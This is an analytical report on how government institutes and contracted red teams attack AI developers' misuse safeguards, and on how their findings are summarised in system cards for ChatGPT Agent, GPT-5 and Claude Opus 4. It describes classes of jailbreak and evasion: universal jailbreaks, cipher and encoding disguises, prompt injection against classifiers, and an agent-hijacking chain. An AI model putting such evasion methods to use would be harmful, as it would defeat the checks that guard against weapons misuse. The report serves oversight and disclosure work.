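# Government and contracted red-team findings in AI developers' safeguards documents

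## Outside testing of AI safeguards and how its results reach the public

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let outsiders attack a model's protections before its release. These outsiders, from a government institute or a private team the developer brings in, try to get help the developer means to withhold, such as guidance on making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer fixes what it can and releases the model. It usually also publishes a system card, a document on the model's capabilities, risks and protections. The card may describe the attack in a paragraph or a single sentence, and most people never see any other account of it.

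That sentence mattered little while models lacked the knowledge to be dangerous, because a developer could argue that the model was unable to help much, whatever anyone got it to say. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model for which that argument fails. Without protections, the model would give real help towards large-scale harm, so the case for releasing it depends on the protections working.

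### The layers under attack

Safeguards are everything that stops a model from giving dangerous help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, sorts safeguards by function in its February 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards apply to people who already have access to the model. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the protections effective as new attacks appear.

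Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, describe how a hypothetical developer might layer its safeguards. A classifier, a separate AI system that looks for dangerous content, first scans the user's request. If the request looks harmful, the classifier blocks it and logs the incident. Otherwise the request goes to the model, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests (refusal training). If the model answers anyway, a second classifier examines the request and the answer together and can block the answer before the user sees it.

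The slower safeguards use the logs. Monitoring across conversations identifies users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. The developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Against layered safeguards like these, a prompt that stops the model from refusing may still be blocked by the second classifier. Developing a prompt that gets past both may take so many failed attempts that the attacker's account is banned first. Bypassing one classifier is therefore a very different finding from bypassing the whole system, and readers of a system card need to know which one the developer is reporting.

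Testers put most of their effort into universal jailbreaks, which work across many different prohibited requests, because these save an attacker more time than jailbreaks that work on a single request. A single-request jailbreak may also reveal only one fact that was already available in a library. Clymer and colleagues model the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the project and has many questions along the way. If every question needs a new jailbreak, the safeguards slow the novice down each time, and at some point it would be faster to work without the model. A universal jailbreak takes effort only once, and the attacker can then use the model as if it had no safeguards.

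There is no agreed definition of a "universal" jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a procedure that a machine or an untrained person can apply to any question and that yields the same response as unrestricted access would. In presenting its own results, AISI uses a looser definition, counting techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. By that measure, it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. An attack that works on seven requests out of ten, with somewhat degraded answers, would fail the first definition but might well meet the second. A developer can therefore report that nobody found a universal jailbreak even though a tester would count that attack as one.

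### Who does the testing

UK AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million in funding a year, though its page on the government's website places it in the Cabinet Office. Its funding is public in either case, so its testers do not rely on developers for their pay, but they do rely on them for access. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Access depends on voluntary agreement, which proved fragile in autumn 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute and 17 days passed before access resumed.

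UK AISI often publishes in its own name, but how much it discloses about safeguards has varied. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour pseudonyms (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024), so outsiders could not tell whose safeguards had done badly. That November, AISI and its American counterpart jointly published a test of a named model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included its safeguards. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, but it presented its headline findings on jailbreaks without naming the systems. In 2026 its list of publications includes evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name, but both are headed as studies of cyber capability rather than of safeguards.

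The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are suited to measuring capability, but testing them cannot show how well the missing safeguards would have worked. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and findings made there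 may never become public.

NIST did not state in its announcement whether CAISI may publish what it finds in an American developer's model. CAISI does publish on some models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, noted CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in spring 2026. But that model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to test it. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence about what CAISI may publish on a model it can access only by agreement.

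Contracted red teams are private organisations or groups of experts whom a developer hires to attack its safeguards. The developer pays, sets the task and decides what to hand over, under a contract that outsiders rarely see. Whether the team may publish therefore varies by contract. The nearest public evidence comes from bug bounties, programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the terms of two. Anthropic's bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's places all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks themselves and would gain from looser terms, but the wording they quote is the developers' own. A negotiated contract could be stricter or looser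 than a bounty's standard terms.

### From a finding to a published sentence

If a tester at UK AISI finds a universal jailbreak for biological requests six weeks before a model's launch, the developer makes most of the decisions that determine what happens to the finding.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI that year: prototypes of safeguards not yet in use, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, and helpful-only models (versions with refusals largely removed). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an overlapping list that adds live classifier scores and details of the safeguard architecture. Testing with such inside information, which a real attacker lacks, is called grey-box testing.

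Information about a product's safeguards can first be lost before testing begins, if testers receive a prototype that differs from the released model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, says the institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model but available earlier. The paper describes the definition of "similar" as an open scientific question. The released model may resist a jailbreak that worked on the proxy, or have a vulnerability that the proxy lacked.

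Next the tester has to show that the attack works, by comparing the answers it gets with those of a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer). Many answers fall in between, so whoever sets the pass mark has considerable influence over whether the test produces a finding.

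The tester then reports to the developer in confidence. This is justified because a working jailbreak is a hazard if it becomes public before someone fixes it. AISI restricts such material to named staff who need it and uses code names for both the companies and the testing exercises. It also aims to tell developers enough to trust the result and act on it, without revealing its full testing method. As a result, the developer may know less than the tester about how far the weakness extends, and the public will know less than the developer.

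The developer's engineers try to reproduce the attack and decide how serious it is. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many developers. Drawing on that experience, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen but contest the severity of findings, decide on their own when to fix them, and do not guarantee that they will act. Each developer also grades by its own rubric, usually unpublished, so a flaw that one company puts in its top category might count as minor at another. If the developer marks our imagined jailbreak down from "universal" to "partial" at this stage, the system card will probably report the lower grade.

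The word "fixed" can describe repairs of different depths. Some block one prompt and its close variants. Others go deeper, as when Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguard design in response to one government finding instead of patching the single exploit. OpenAI's repairs in 2025 included changes to product engineering and policy enforcement, and further training for its classifiers.

In a retest, the original finder attacks the repaired safeguards again to see whether the fix holds. This is a stronger check than replaying the old prompts, which any developer can do alone. A replay shows only that those prompts now fail, while the finder knows why the attack worked and will try variants that the fix may have missed. OpenAI describes its work with UK AISI as a cycle in which the institute probed, the company strengthened its safeguards, and the testing repeated. Such cycles often end at the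 launch date. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that a standard test takes one to two weeks and an intensive one several weeks. A repair made in the last days before release is therefore the least likely to get a proper retest, even though it may well be the most important one.

Last, the developer writes the summary. It should leave out the prompts and the harmful answers, but it can also omit details for no obvious safety reason, such as how many jailbreaks the testers found, how long they needed and whether they ever attacked the repaired version. The wording also affects whether a claim can be checked. In its 2025 post, Anthropic writes of one group of weaknesses, "We have patched these vulnerabilities", and of another that the findings "drove improvements to our detection systems". Someone could test the first claim and find it false, but the second would be true even if the attack still worked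 half the time.

The public may also learn a tester's judgement second-hand, from the developer. OpenAI reports it as "UK AISI's view" that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. A day later, AISI published a short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, in which it called the work voluntary and referred readers to the two companies' posts for the substance. It is unlikely to have done so if it thought those posts were misleading. But AISI did not state the judgement itself, so readers cannot tell what qualifications it might have added.

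None of this requires bad faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to understate red-team findings, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. This seems right but incomplete, since both companies volunteered a fair number of unflattering findings in their 2025 posts without any evident duty to do so.

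### Inside access and the meaning of "hours to jailbreak"

Grey-box access makes testers much faster. A tester who can see the classifier's score learns whether a blocked attempt came close, which an ordinary attacker can't tell, and can abandon an unpromising approach after minutes instead of days. Anthropic says its documentation spared the government's testers from "searching blindly". Testers can also switch off one layer of safeguards to examine the layer behind it. Because testers have weeks and the eventual attackers have years, there is a strong case for giving testers every advantage. UK AISI regards helpful-only models and the ability to turn safeguards on and off as necessary for good work.

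OpenAI reasonably objects to using the hours a tester needed as an estimate of the effort a criminal would need. UK AISI's testers had non-public tools and information, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans accounts. Real attackers have neither benefit, and few have the institute's expertise. On these grounds, the tester's hours are too low an estimate.

But there are also reasons to think them too high. Only one of many attackers has to find a jailbreak, because the others can then copy or buy it. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them. A test that finds no jailbreak in a hundred hours also doesn't show whether another hour would have produced one.

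Clymer and colleagues propose a correction for bans. Constant bans would waste the red team's time and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves banning off during the main test and tells the testers each time they would have lost an account. A second team separately measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the result for each lost account. If a tester needs 10 hours and would have lost four accounts, and a new account takes 6 hours to obtain, the corrected figure is 10 + 4 × 6 = 34 hours. The correction's accuracy depends on the estimated time to obtain an account, and part of that estimate has to come from expert judgement because some ways of getting a false account are illegal to try. The correction also doesn't account for the inside information, which nobody has a comparable way to convert into hours.

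The hours needed to find a jailbreak are more useful for comparison, if the same team had the same access and tried the same kind of request each time. AISI reported a fortyfold rise in the time it needed to find biological misuse jailbreaks between two models released six months apart. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher attributed such gains to targeted investment by companies, for instance in separate classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more capable. The researcher also warned that robustness varies greatly with the subject of the request, the provider and the kind of access. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests, and that figure does not apply to other kinds of harm.

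### Seven questions for each case

Outsiders can trace how a red-team finding became a published sentence much more fully for some models than for others. Seven questions show the differences. When a question has no public answer, the reader has only the developer's word to rely on, or no one's, but this does not show that anything went wrong.

1. Which version did the testers attack? The best answer is the launch configuration, the exact combination of model and safeguards that the public receives.
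2. What access did they have? Success with live classifier scores and no bans means less than success from an ordinary account. With failure it is the other way round: a team that had every advantage and still found nothing is better evidence for the safeguards than a team that had none.
3. How long did they have? Forty hours from one specialist and two hours each from twenty newcomers are different tests, so a total in hours needs a headcount beside it.
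4. What did they find? The answer should cover the kind of harm, whether the attack beat one layer or the whole stack, and whose definition of "universal" applies.
5. Who says that the developer fixed it? It may be the developer, the finder or a third party.
6. Did the finder retest the launch configuration? Testers may have retested an intermediate version, after which the developer changed something else.
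7. Did the finder publish its own account? If so, a reader can lay the two side by side and look for what one has and the other lacks. If not, the developer's summary is the whole public record, and its omissions are invisible.

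## ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5: testing from May to August 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for users. It was the first product the company treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level its internal rules reserve for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. From then on, its argument for release relied on how well those safeguards worked.

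OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the public account of the testing. It seems to be the first system card to state how many universal jailbreaks a government institute found. OpenAI describes the chapter on biological safeguards as a summary of an internal report, with details that might help attackers left out.

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse any help with weapons and to stay general on topics that have both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a slower monitor, a reasoning model that determined whether the user could see the answer. The last layer was banning accounts. On a set of hard prompts from expert red teamers, training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, so about one prompt in eight depended on the later layers. The slower monitor caught 83.8% of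 the dangerous examples in a separate test, which OpenAI had filled with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version.

### Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent

UK AISI's testers started with o3, an older model, and an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI gave them biological questions to try to get the model to answer. They could also read the monitor's written reasoning and OpenAI's policy. Over four rounds of attack and repair, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI writes that the seven "were all patched" and that it will share the updated system with the testers for further work.

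OpenAI's paragraph does not make clear who found the seven attacks. It says that both UK AISI and CAISI received early access, then attributes the attacks to "they". The seven are almost certainly UK AISI's, since OpenAI goes on to praise that institute's investigations, but then the paragraph gives no result for CAISI's share of the safeguards testing. The count also includes only attacks that carried over to ChatGPT Agent, so it leaves out any that worked on o3 but failed on the new product.

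OpenAI also doesn't define "universal" here. Because the company chose the questions, the word can only mean "across OpenAI's list", and OpenAI doesn't say how long the list was or how many answers an attack had to produce. The closest thing to a published standard is in the terms of a GPT-5 bounty, which opened for applications in late August (OpenAI, 2025). To win the $25,000 prize, an applicant had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. It is unknown whether UK AISI's seven attacks would have met that standard.

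OpenAI promises further testing in the card it published on launch day. It reports no retest of the seven repairs before the public release.

OpenAI published the number, which it could have left out if it had wanted to hide bad news. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised the detailed system card and the extensive outside red teaming as a model for other developers.

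### Biosecurity specialists, FAR.AI and a quiz for novices

OpenAI also recruited 16 people from its Red Teaming Network, each with a PhD relevant to biosafety and experience of earlier campaigns. They used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface, with early versions of the classifier and monitor running. Each picked a rubric, a marking scheme for dangerous content, and tried to score as highly on it as possible. The group made 110 submissions that it considered unsafe and 69 that it considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 where the model was too cautious. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

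VentureBeat, writing a day after the launch, compared the 16 with only the 110, which would be a rate of about 15%, while the card's own total gives 9%. The article also said the 16 specialists did 40 hours of testing, but those hours were FAR.AI's. It described the specialists' biological campaign as a mix of biological attacks and prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent).

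VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had resolved 16 critical vulnerabilities, but OpenAI said only that it had either patched each of the 16 or decided, after human review, that the policy allowed the content. It did not say how many fell into each group, and only OpenAI can tell which were which. If reviewers cleared 12, for example, the specialists had found four weaknesses.

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, spread its 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also judged ChatGPT Agent more resilient to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

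Another campaign tested whether people without training in biology could get useful help from ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards on. A contractor recruited participants with backgrounds in other sciences, who each took two one-hour quizzes on making a biological agent, one with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT Agent as well. On abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, the averages were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

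OpenAI concluded that the product had no large effect, and the results support that. But the study was designed to detect an improvement of 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The bigger problem is that OpenAI cited the quiz as evidence that users are unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge over many sessions. In OpenAI's own threat model, the attacker works for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz provides very little evidence about an effort that long. OpenAI made the same argument for GPT-5.

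The test of account bans is more convincing. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. The process queued every red teamer active on those days for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

### GPT-5, three weeks later

GPT-5 came out on 7 August. OpenAI again treated the reasoning version as High capability and protected it with the monitors it had built for ChatGPT Agent. It did not retest those monitors separately, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reprints the July scores.

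UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without degrading its answers. The monitor flagged the outputs from all but one of them. That one got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI writes that it "is being patched", so the company released the model before it had finished fixing a jailbreak it knew about. OpenAI did not call this jailbreak universal, so it may have worked on only a narrow set of requests.

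OpenAI argued that anyone developing the jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. This argument is reasonable for the person who develops the attack, but much weaker for anyone who copies or buys the finished prompt, because they skip the failed attempts.

The contracted testing was larger than in July. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biological fields to look for jailbreaks through the API, the interface that software developers use. They filed 46 reports over ten days and about 380 hours of work. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

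Gray Swan, a company that runs a public arena for attacking AI models, supplied 277 reports of successful jailbreaks from 28,367 attempts (just under 1%). OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor would have stopped 58 of the 60, and OpenAI attributed the other two to errors in its grading.

Showing that the monitor would have blocked a recorded attack is a weaker result than blocking a live one, because a live attacker who runs into the monitor will try something else. The Gray Swan campaign produced some evidence about live attackers. On average, the system blocked people attempting jailbreaks once every four messages.

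FAR.AI's second engagement is the most useful for comparing accounts, because FAR.AI also published its own. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the API and found several partial vulnerabilities and "a potential end-to-end attack", which bypassed the monitoring but badly degraded the answers. OpenAI also reported that FAR.AI found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still gave high-quality output. FAR.AI wrote in its newsletter that autumn, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that it "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before deployment.

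Both accounts can be true. An attack can get past every real-time layer and still return poor answers, and "real-time" doesn't cover bans that might follow. But OpenAI's word "potential" makes the bypass sound unproven, and FAR.AI leaves out the loss of quality, which may decide whether the attack was any use to a criminal. OpenAI had a reason to make the finding sound minor, and FAR.AI had a reason to make it sound important, since it was appealing for donations in the same newsletter.

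FAR.AI described the fixes more favourably than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that it was acting on "some" of the vulnerabilities FAR.AI had found and would strengthen the system after release. It referred readers to its section on remaining risks for any it had not addressed. That section covers general topics, such as grey areas in policy and the difficulty of telling a developer from that developer's customers, but no particular FAR.AI finding is recognisable in it.

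Published figures for the total time spent red teaming GPT-5 differ. CyberScoop, a security news site, quoted the system card in August 2025 as giving "more than 9,000 hours". The card now gives more than 5,000 hours, from over 400 outside testers, and an OpenAI spokesperson gave SC Media about the same figure. The lower number may be a correction, but it shows that a system card can change after people have quoted it.

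### What OpenAI added in September

On 12 September OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), which section 1 cited on the testers' access. The post covers the same work and includes a good deal that neither card had disclosed. Anthropic published a parallel post about its own models.

| | OpenAI, July card | OpenAI, August card | OpenAI, September post |
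|---|---|---|---|
| Start of UK AISI's testing | Not given | Not given | May 2025 |
| UK AISI's findings | Seven universal attacks | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat every layer | More than a dozen vulnerability reports across both products |
| Bans on UK AISI's testers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Switched off |
| Flaws in product configuration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A set of them, number not given |
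| Repairs | All seven patched | One jailbreak "being patched" | Some reports led to fixes |
| UK AISI's overall view | Not given | Not given | Safeguards "substantially strengthened" |
| CAISI's findings | None reported | None reported | Two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent |

The dozen or more vulnerability reports are consistent with the count of seven attacks, because a report may describe a universal jailbreak, a weakness in one classifier or a product setting. Nobody has published a list matching the reports to the attacks. The phrase "all patched" applies only to the seven attacks. OpenAI writes that it "triaged" the reports, meaning that it sorted them by urgency, and that some led to changes, but it doesn't claim to have fixed them all.

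The most important addition is the configuration flaws, which allowed harmful content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI's cards repeatedly rely on the argument that an attacker would set off flags and lose the account. Content that never triggers moderation presumably raises no flags either, so that argument did not apply to anyone who found one of these flaws before it was fixed. OpenAI reports that it fixed them but not when, so it is unclear whether any of them existed in a product the public was using.

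In the GPT-5 card in August, OpenAI wrote that creating the worst jailbreak "would have resulted in numerous flags". Readers learned only in September that this was hypothetical because OpenAI had switched off enforcement for UK AISI's testers. UK AISI therefore never tested whether bans would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI writes that, by the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of moderation flags. Such attacks were therefore still possible, though difficult. It is plausible that the safeguards had improved, since teams from both organisations met about once a week and OpenAI built special configurations for the institute to attack. But OpenAI gives no figure for the effort needed in May or in August, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

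OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other stress-testing "for our biological safeguards". This looks like the GPT-5 card's total for all red-team campaigns, including those on violent attacks and prompt injection, so the hours spent on biology alone must have been fewer.

AISI's own short post of 13 September confirms that OpenAI gave the institute in-depth access. It does not mention seven attacks, a dozen reports or a jailbreak that bypassed every layer, or assess any fix. The institute's list of red-team posts contains no separate report on the safeguards of either product.

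### CAISI's attack on the released product

The American agency, CAISI, looked at what an outsider could do to an innocent user whose agent was logged in to websites for them, whereas UK AISI had played a malicious user trying to get dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, but the team attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. The testing was therefore partly post-deployment, and the public could have been using the product while it still had the flaws.

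CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities with help from ChatGPT Agent. The team at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) The testers then combined the two flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself. The full chain worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

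CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI does not say when CAISI reported the attack, so it is unknown how long users were exposed. It also does not say whether anyone else had found the flaws.

A one-day fix is plausible for ordinary software bugs, which engineers can often locate and remove. Hijacking is harder to remove because it exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions it encounters while working. In OpenAI's July tests, ChatGPT Agent resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions planted in web pages, but only 67% of planted instructions to find sensitive data and send it out. A version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, resisted 75% of these data-theft instructions. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters around it. They suggest that OpenAI broke CAISI's chain by fixing the two software flaws, while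 hijacking remained a risk for any future chain.

### How far "all patched" reaches

OpenAI is the only named source for the claim that it patched all seven universal attacks. VentureBeat repeated the claim from the card. The US government gave limited support to OpenAI's account of the repairs. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice published on 25 September, said that CAISI's research in partnership with UK AISI had led to "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. FAR.AI said that the problem it had found in GPT-5 was fixed, but did not describe a retest.

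None of this suggests that OpenAI's statement is false, and UK AISI had every opportunity to object. The statement's scope is less clear, because OpenAI does not specify for any of the seven whether it blocked particular prompts or removed the underlying weakness.

Some of what OpenAI reported in September suggests repairs that went beyond individual prompts. It retrained its classifiers and used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. Training on many attacks at once can protect against similar ones, but results on the same attacks can't show whether it did.

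The closest thing to a published retest is UK AISI's continued testing of the same monitors in GPT-5. Three weeks after OpenAI had declared the seven earlier jailbreaks patched, UK AISI had a jailbreak that beat every layer. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it was new or a variant of one of the seven, but either way the repairs had not stopped attacks of this general kind. OpenAI never claimed that they had. In both system cards it acknowledges that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release, and it relies on bans, bounties and quick repairs to limit the damage. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

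OpenAI did not mention the GPT-5 jailbreak separately in its September post. The company added a section to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, but the card still describes the jailbreak as "being patched".

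## Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: government testing of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic had faced a similar decision two months before OpenAI. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with extra protection against misuse for biological weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model needed it. The British and American institutes also attacked this protection and found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic published a long system card and a separate safeguards report at launch, but the institutes' findings became public only in September, in five short paragraphs of a blog post.

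### Why Opus 4 got new classifiers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, groups protections into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) is required when a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability.

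Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable and 5 times or more a significant extra risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but not by enough for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3, so Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution. For Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, the ratio was 1.70, and Anthropic kept the older protections.

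The main new safeguard was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that screen both requests and answers in real time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and clearly permissible. It then generated artificial requests and answers of all three kinds and trained the classifiers to block the prohibited ones and allow the rest.

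Anthropic announced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and acknowledged that an early prototype resisted jailbreaks well but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic later wrote that an improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but still added 23.7% to computing costs.

At launch, the classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not intend them to stop jailbreaks that work on a single request or to hide isolated facts. It assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on what its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) calls "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as one that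 works on any question.

### What readers could know in May

In the safeguards report, which is redacted in its public version, Anthropic argues that its protections met the ASL-3 standard. The report's best evidence from human attackers comes from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak from what seems to be the same challenge, so answering all eight questions apparently wasn't enough to count as one.

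The challenge tested earlier and larger classifiers than those on Opus 4, and they guarded against chemical rather than biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that the released system might be less robust than these results imply.

Anthropic relied more on automated tests for the classifiers it was about to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Both results cover only attacks Anthropic already knew about.

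Before launch, Anthropic also ran a bug bounty on the near-final classifiers, which were guarding the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and unnamed "external partners" tested release candidates. The bounty and other red teaming turned up "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and Anthropic had "effective remediations available" for all of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were or who found them, and "available" doesn't necessarily mean that it had applied the remedies by launch day.

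Both government institutes appear in the system card but not in the public safeguards report. The card uses the American institute's old name, the US AI Safety Institute. (It became CAISI in June 2025, according to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI*.) Anthropic writes in the card that both institutes tested Opus 4 before release for catastrophic risks from weapons, cyber attacks and autonomous action. Anthropic gives no results and does not mention either institute testing the classifiers.

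The contracted specialists named in the card also measured the model's capabilities. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte, for example, spent three days questioning versions with and without refusals to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would raise the risk. Anthropic's only statement about government testing of safeguards was its expectation that "government partners will help validate our security measures".

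Readers in May could learn that somebody had found jailbreaks and that two governments had tested the model's capabilities, but not that the governments had also attacked the classifiers. Anthropic disclosed this in its September post, where it wrote that both institutes had received several early versions and had looked for weaknesses before release. The institutes may have been among the unnamed partners in May, and the unredacted report may name them. Anthropic revised the system card in July and again ten days before the September post, but the only changes it lists are a footnote, formatting and corrected coding scores.

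The record for Opus 4.1, an incremental update released in August, is harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that it "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners". A month later it wrote that the institutes had tested its classifiers "on models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment". Both statements can be true if the addendum refers only to capability tests, the subject of the surrounding passage. But a reader relying on the addendum would reasonably have concluded that neither institute had tested anything new before the release.

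### Five kinds of weakness

By the time of the September post, the institutes' testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave them its record of known vulnerabilities and told them which specific requests it prohibits. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

Anthropic presents five kinds of weakness as examples, so the full list may be longer.

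| Kind of weakness | Universal jailbreak? | Anthropic's stated response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection against early classifiers | Not stated | Patched |
| Harmful exchanges encoded to avoid standard detection | Yes, one | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and similar methods | Not stated | Improved detection |
| Disguises tailored to Anthropic's own defences | Yes, more than one | Made targeted improvements to filtering |
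| Automated refinement of an existing attack | Yes, one | Using it to improve the safeguards |

If none of these overlap, the testers found at least four universal jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't define "universal jailbreak" in the post, so it is unclear whether all four would have met the "highly effective" standard in its safeguards report.

Anthropic's clearest claim of a fix concerns prompt injection, which here means planting text that misleads the classifier. These attacks bypassed detection entirely, and Anthropic says it has patched the vulnerability. It refers to "early classifiers", so the testers probably found the flaw before launch, and the public product may never have had it.

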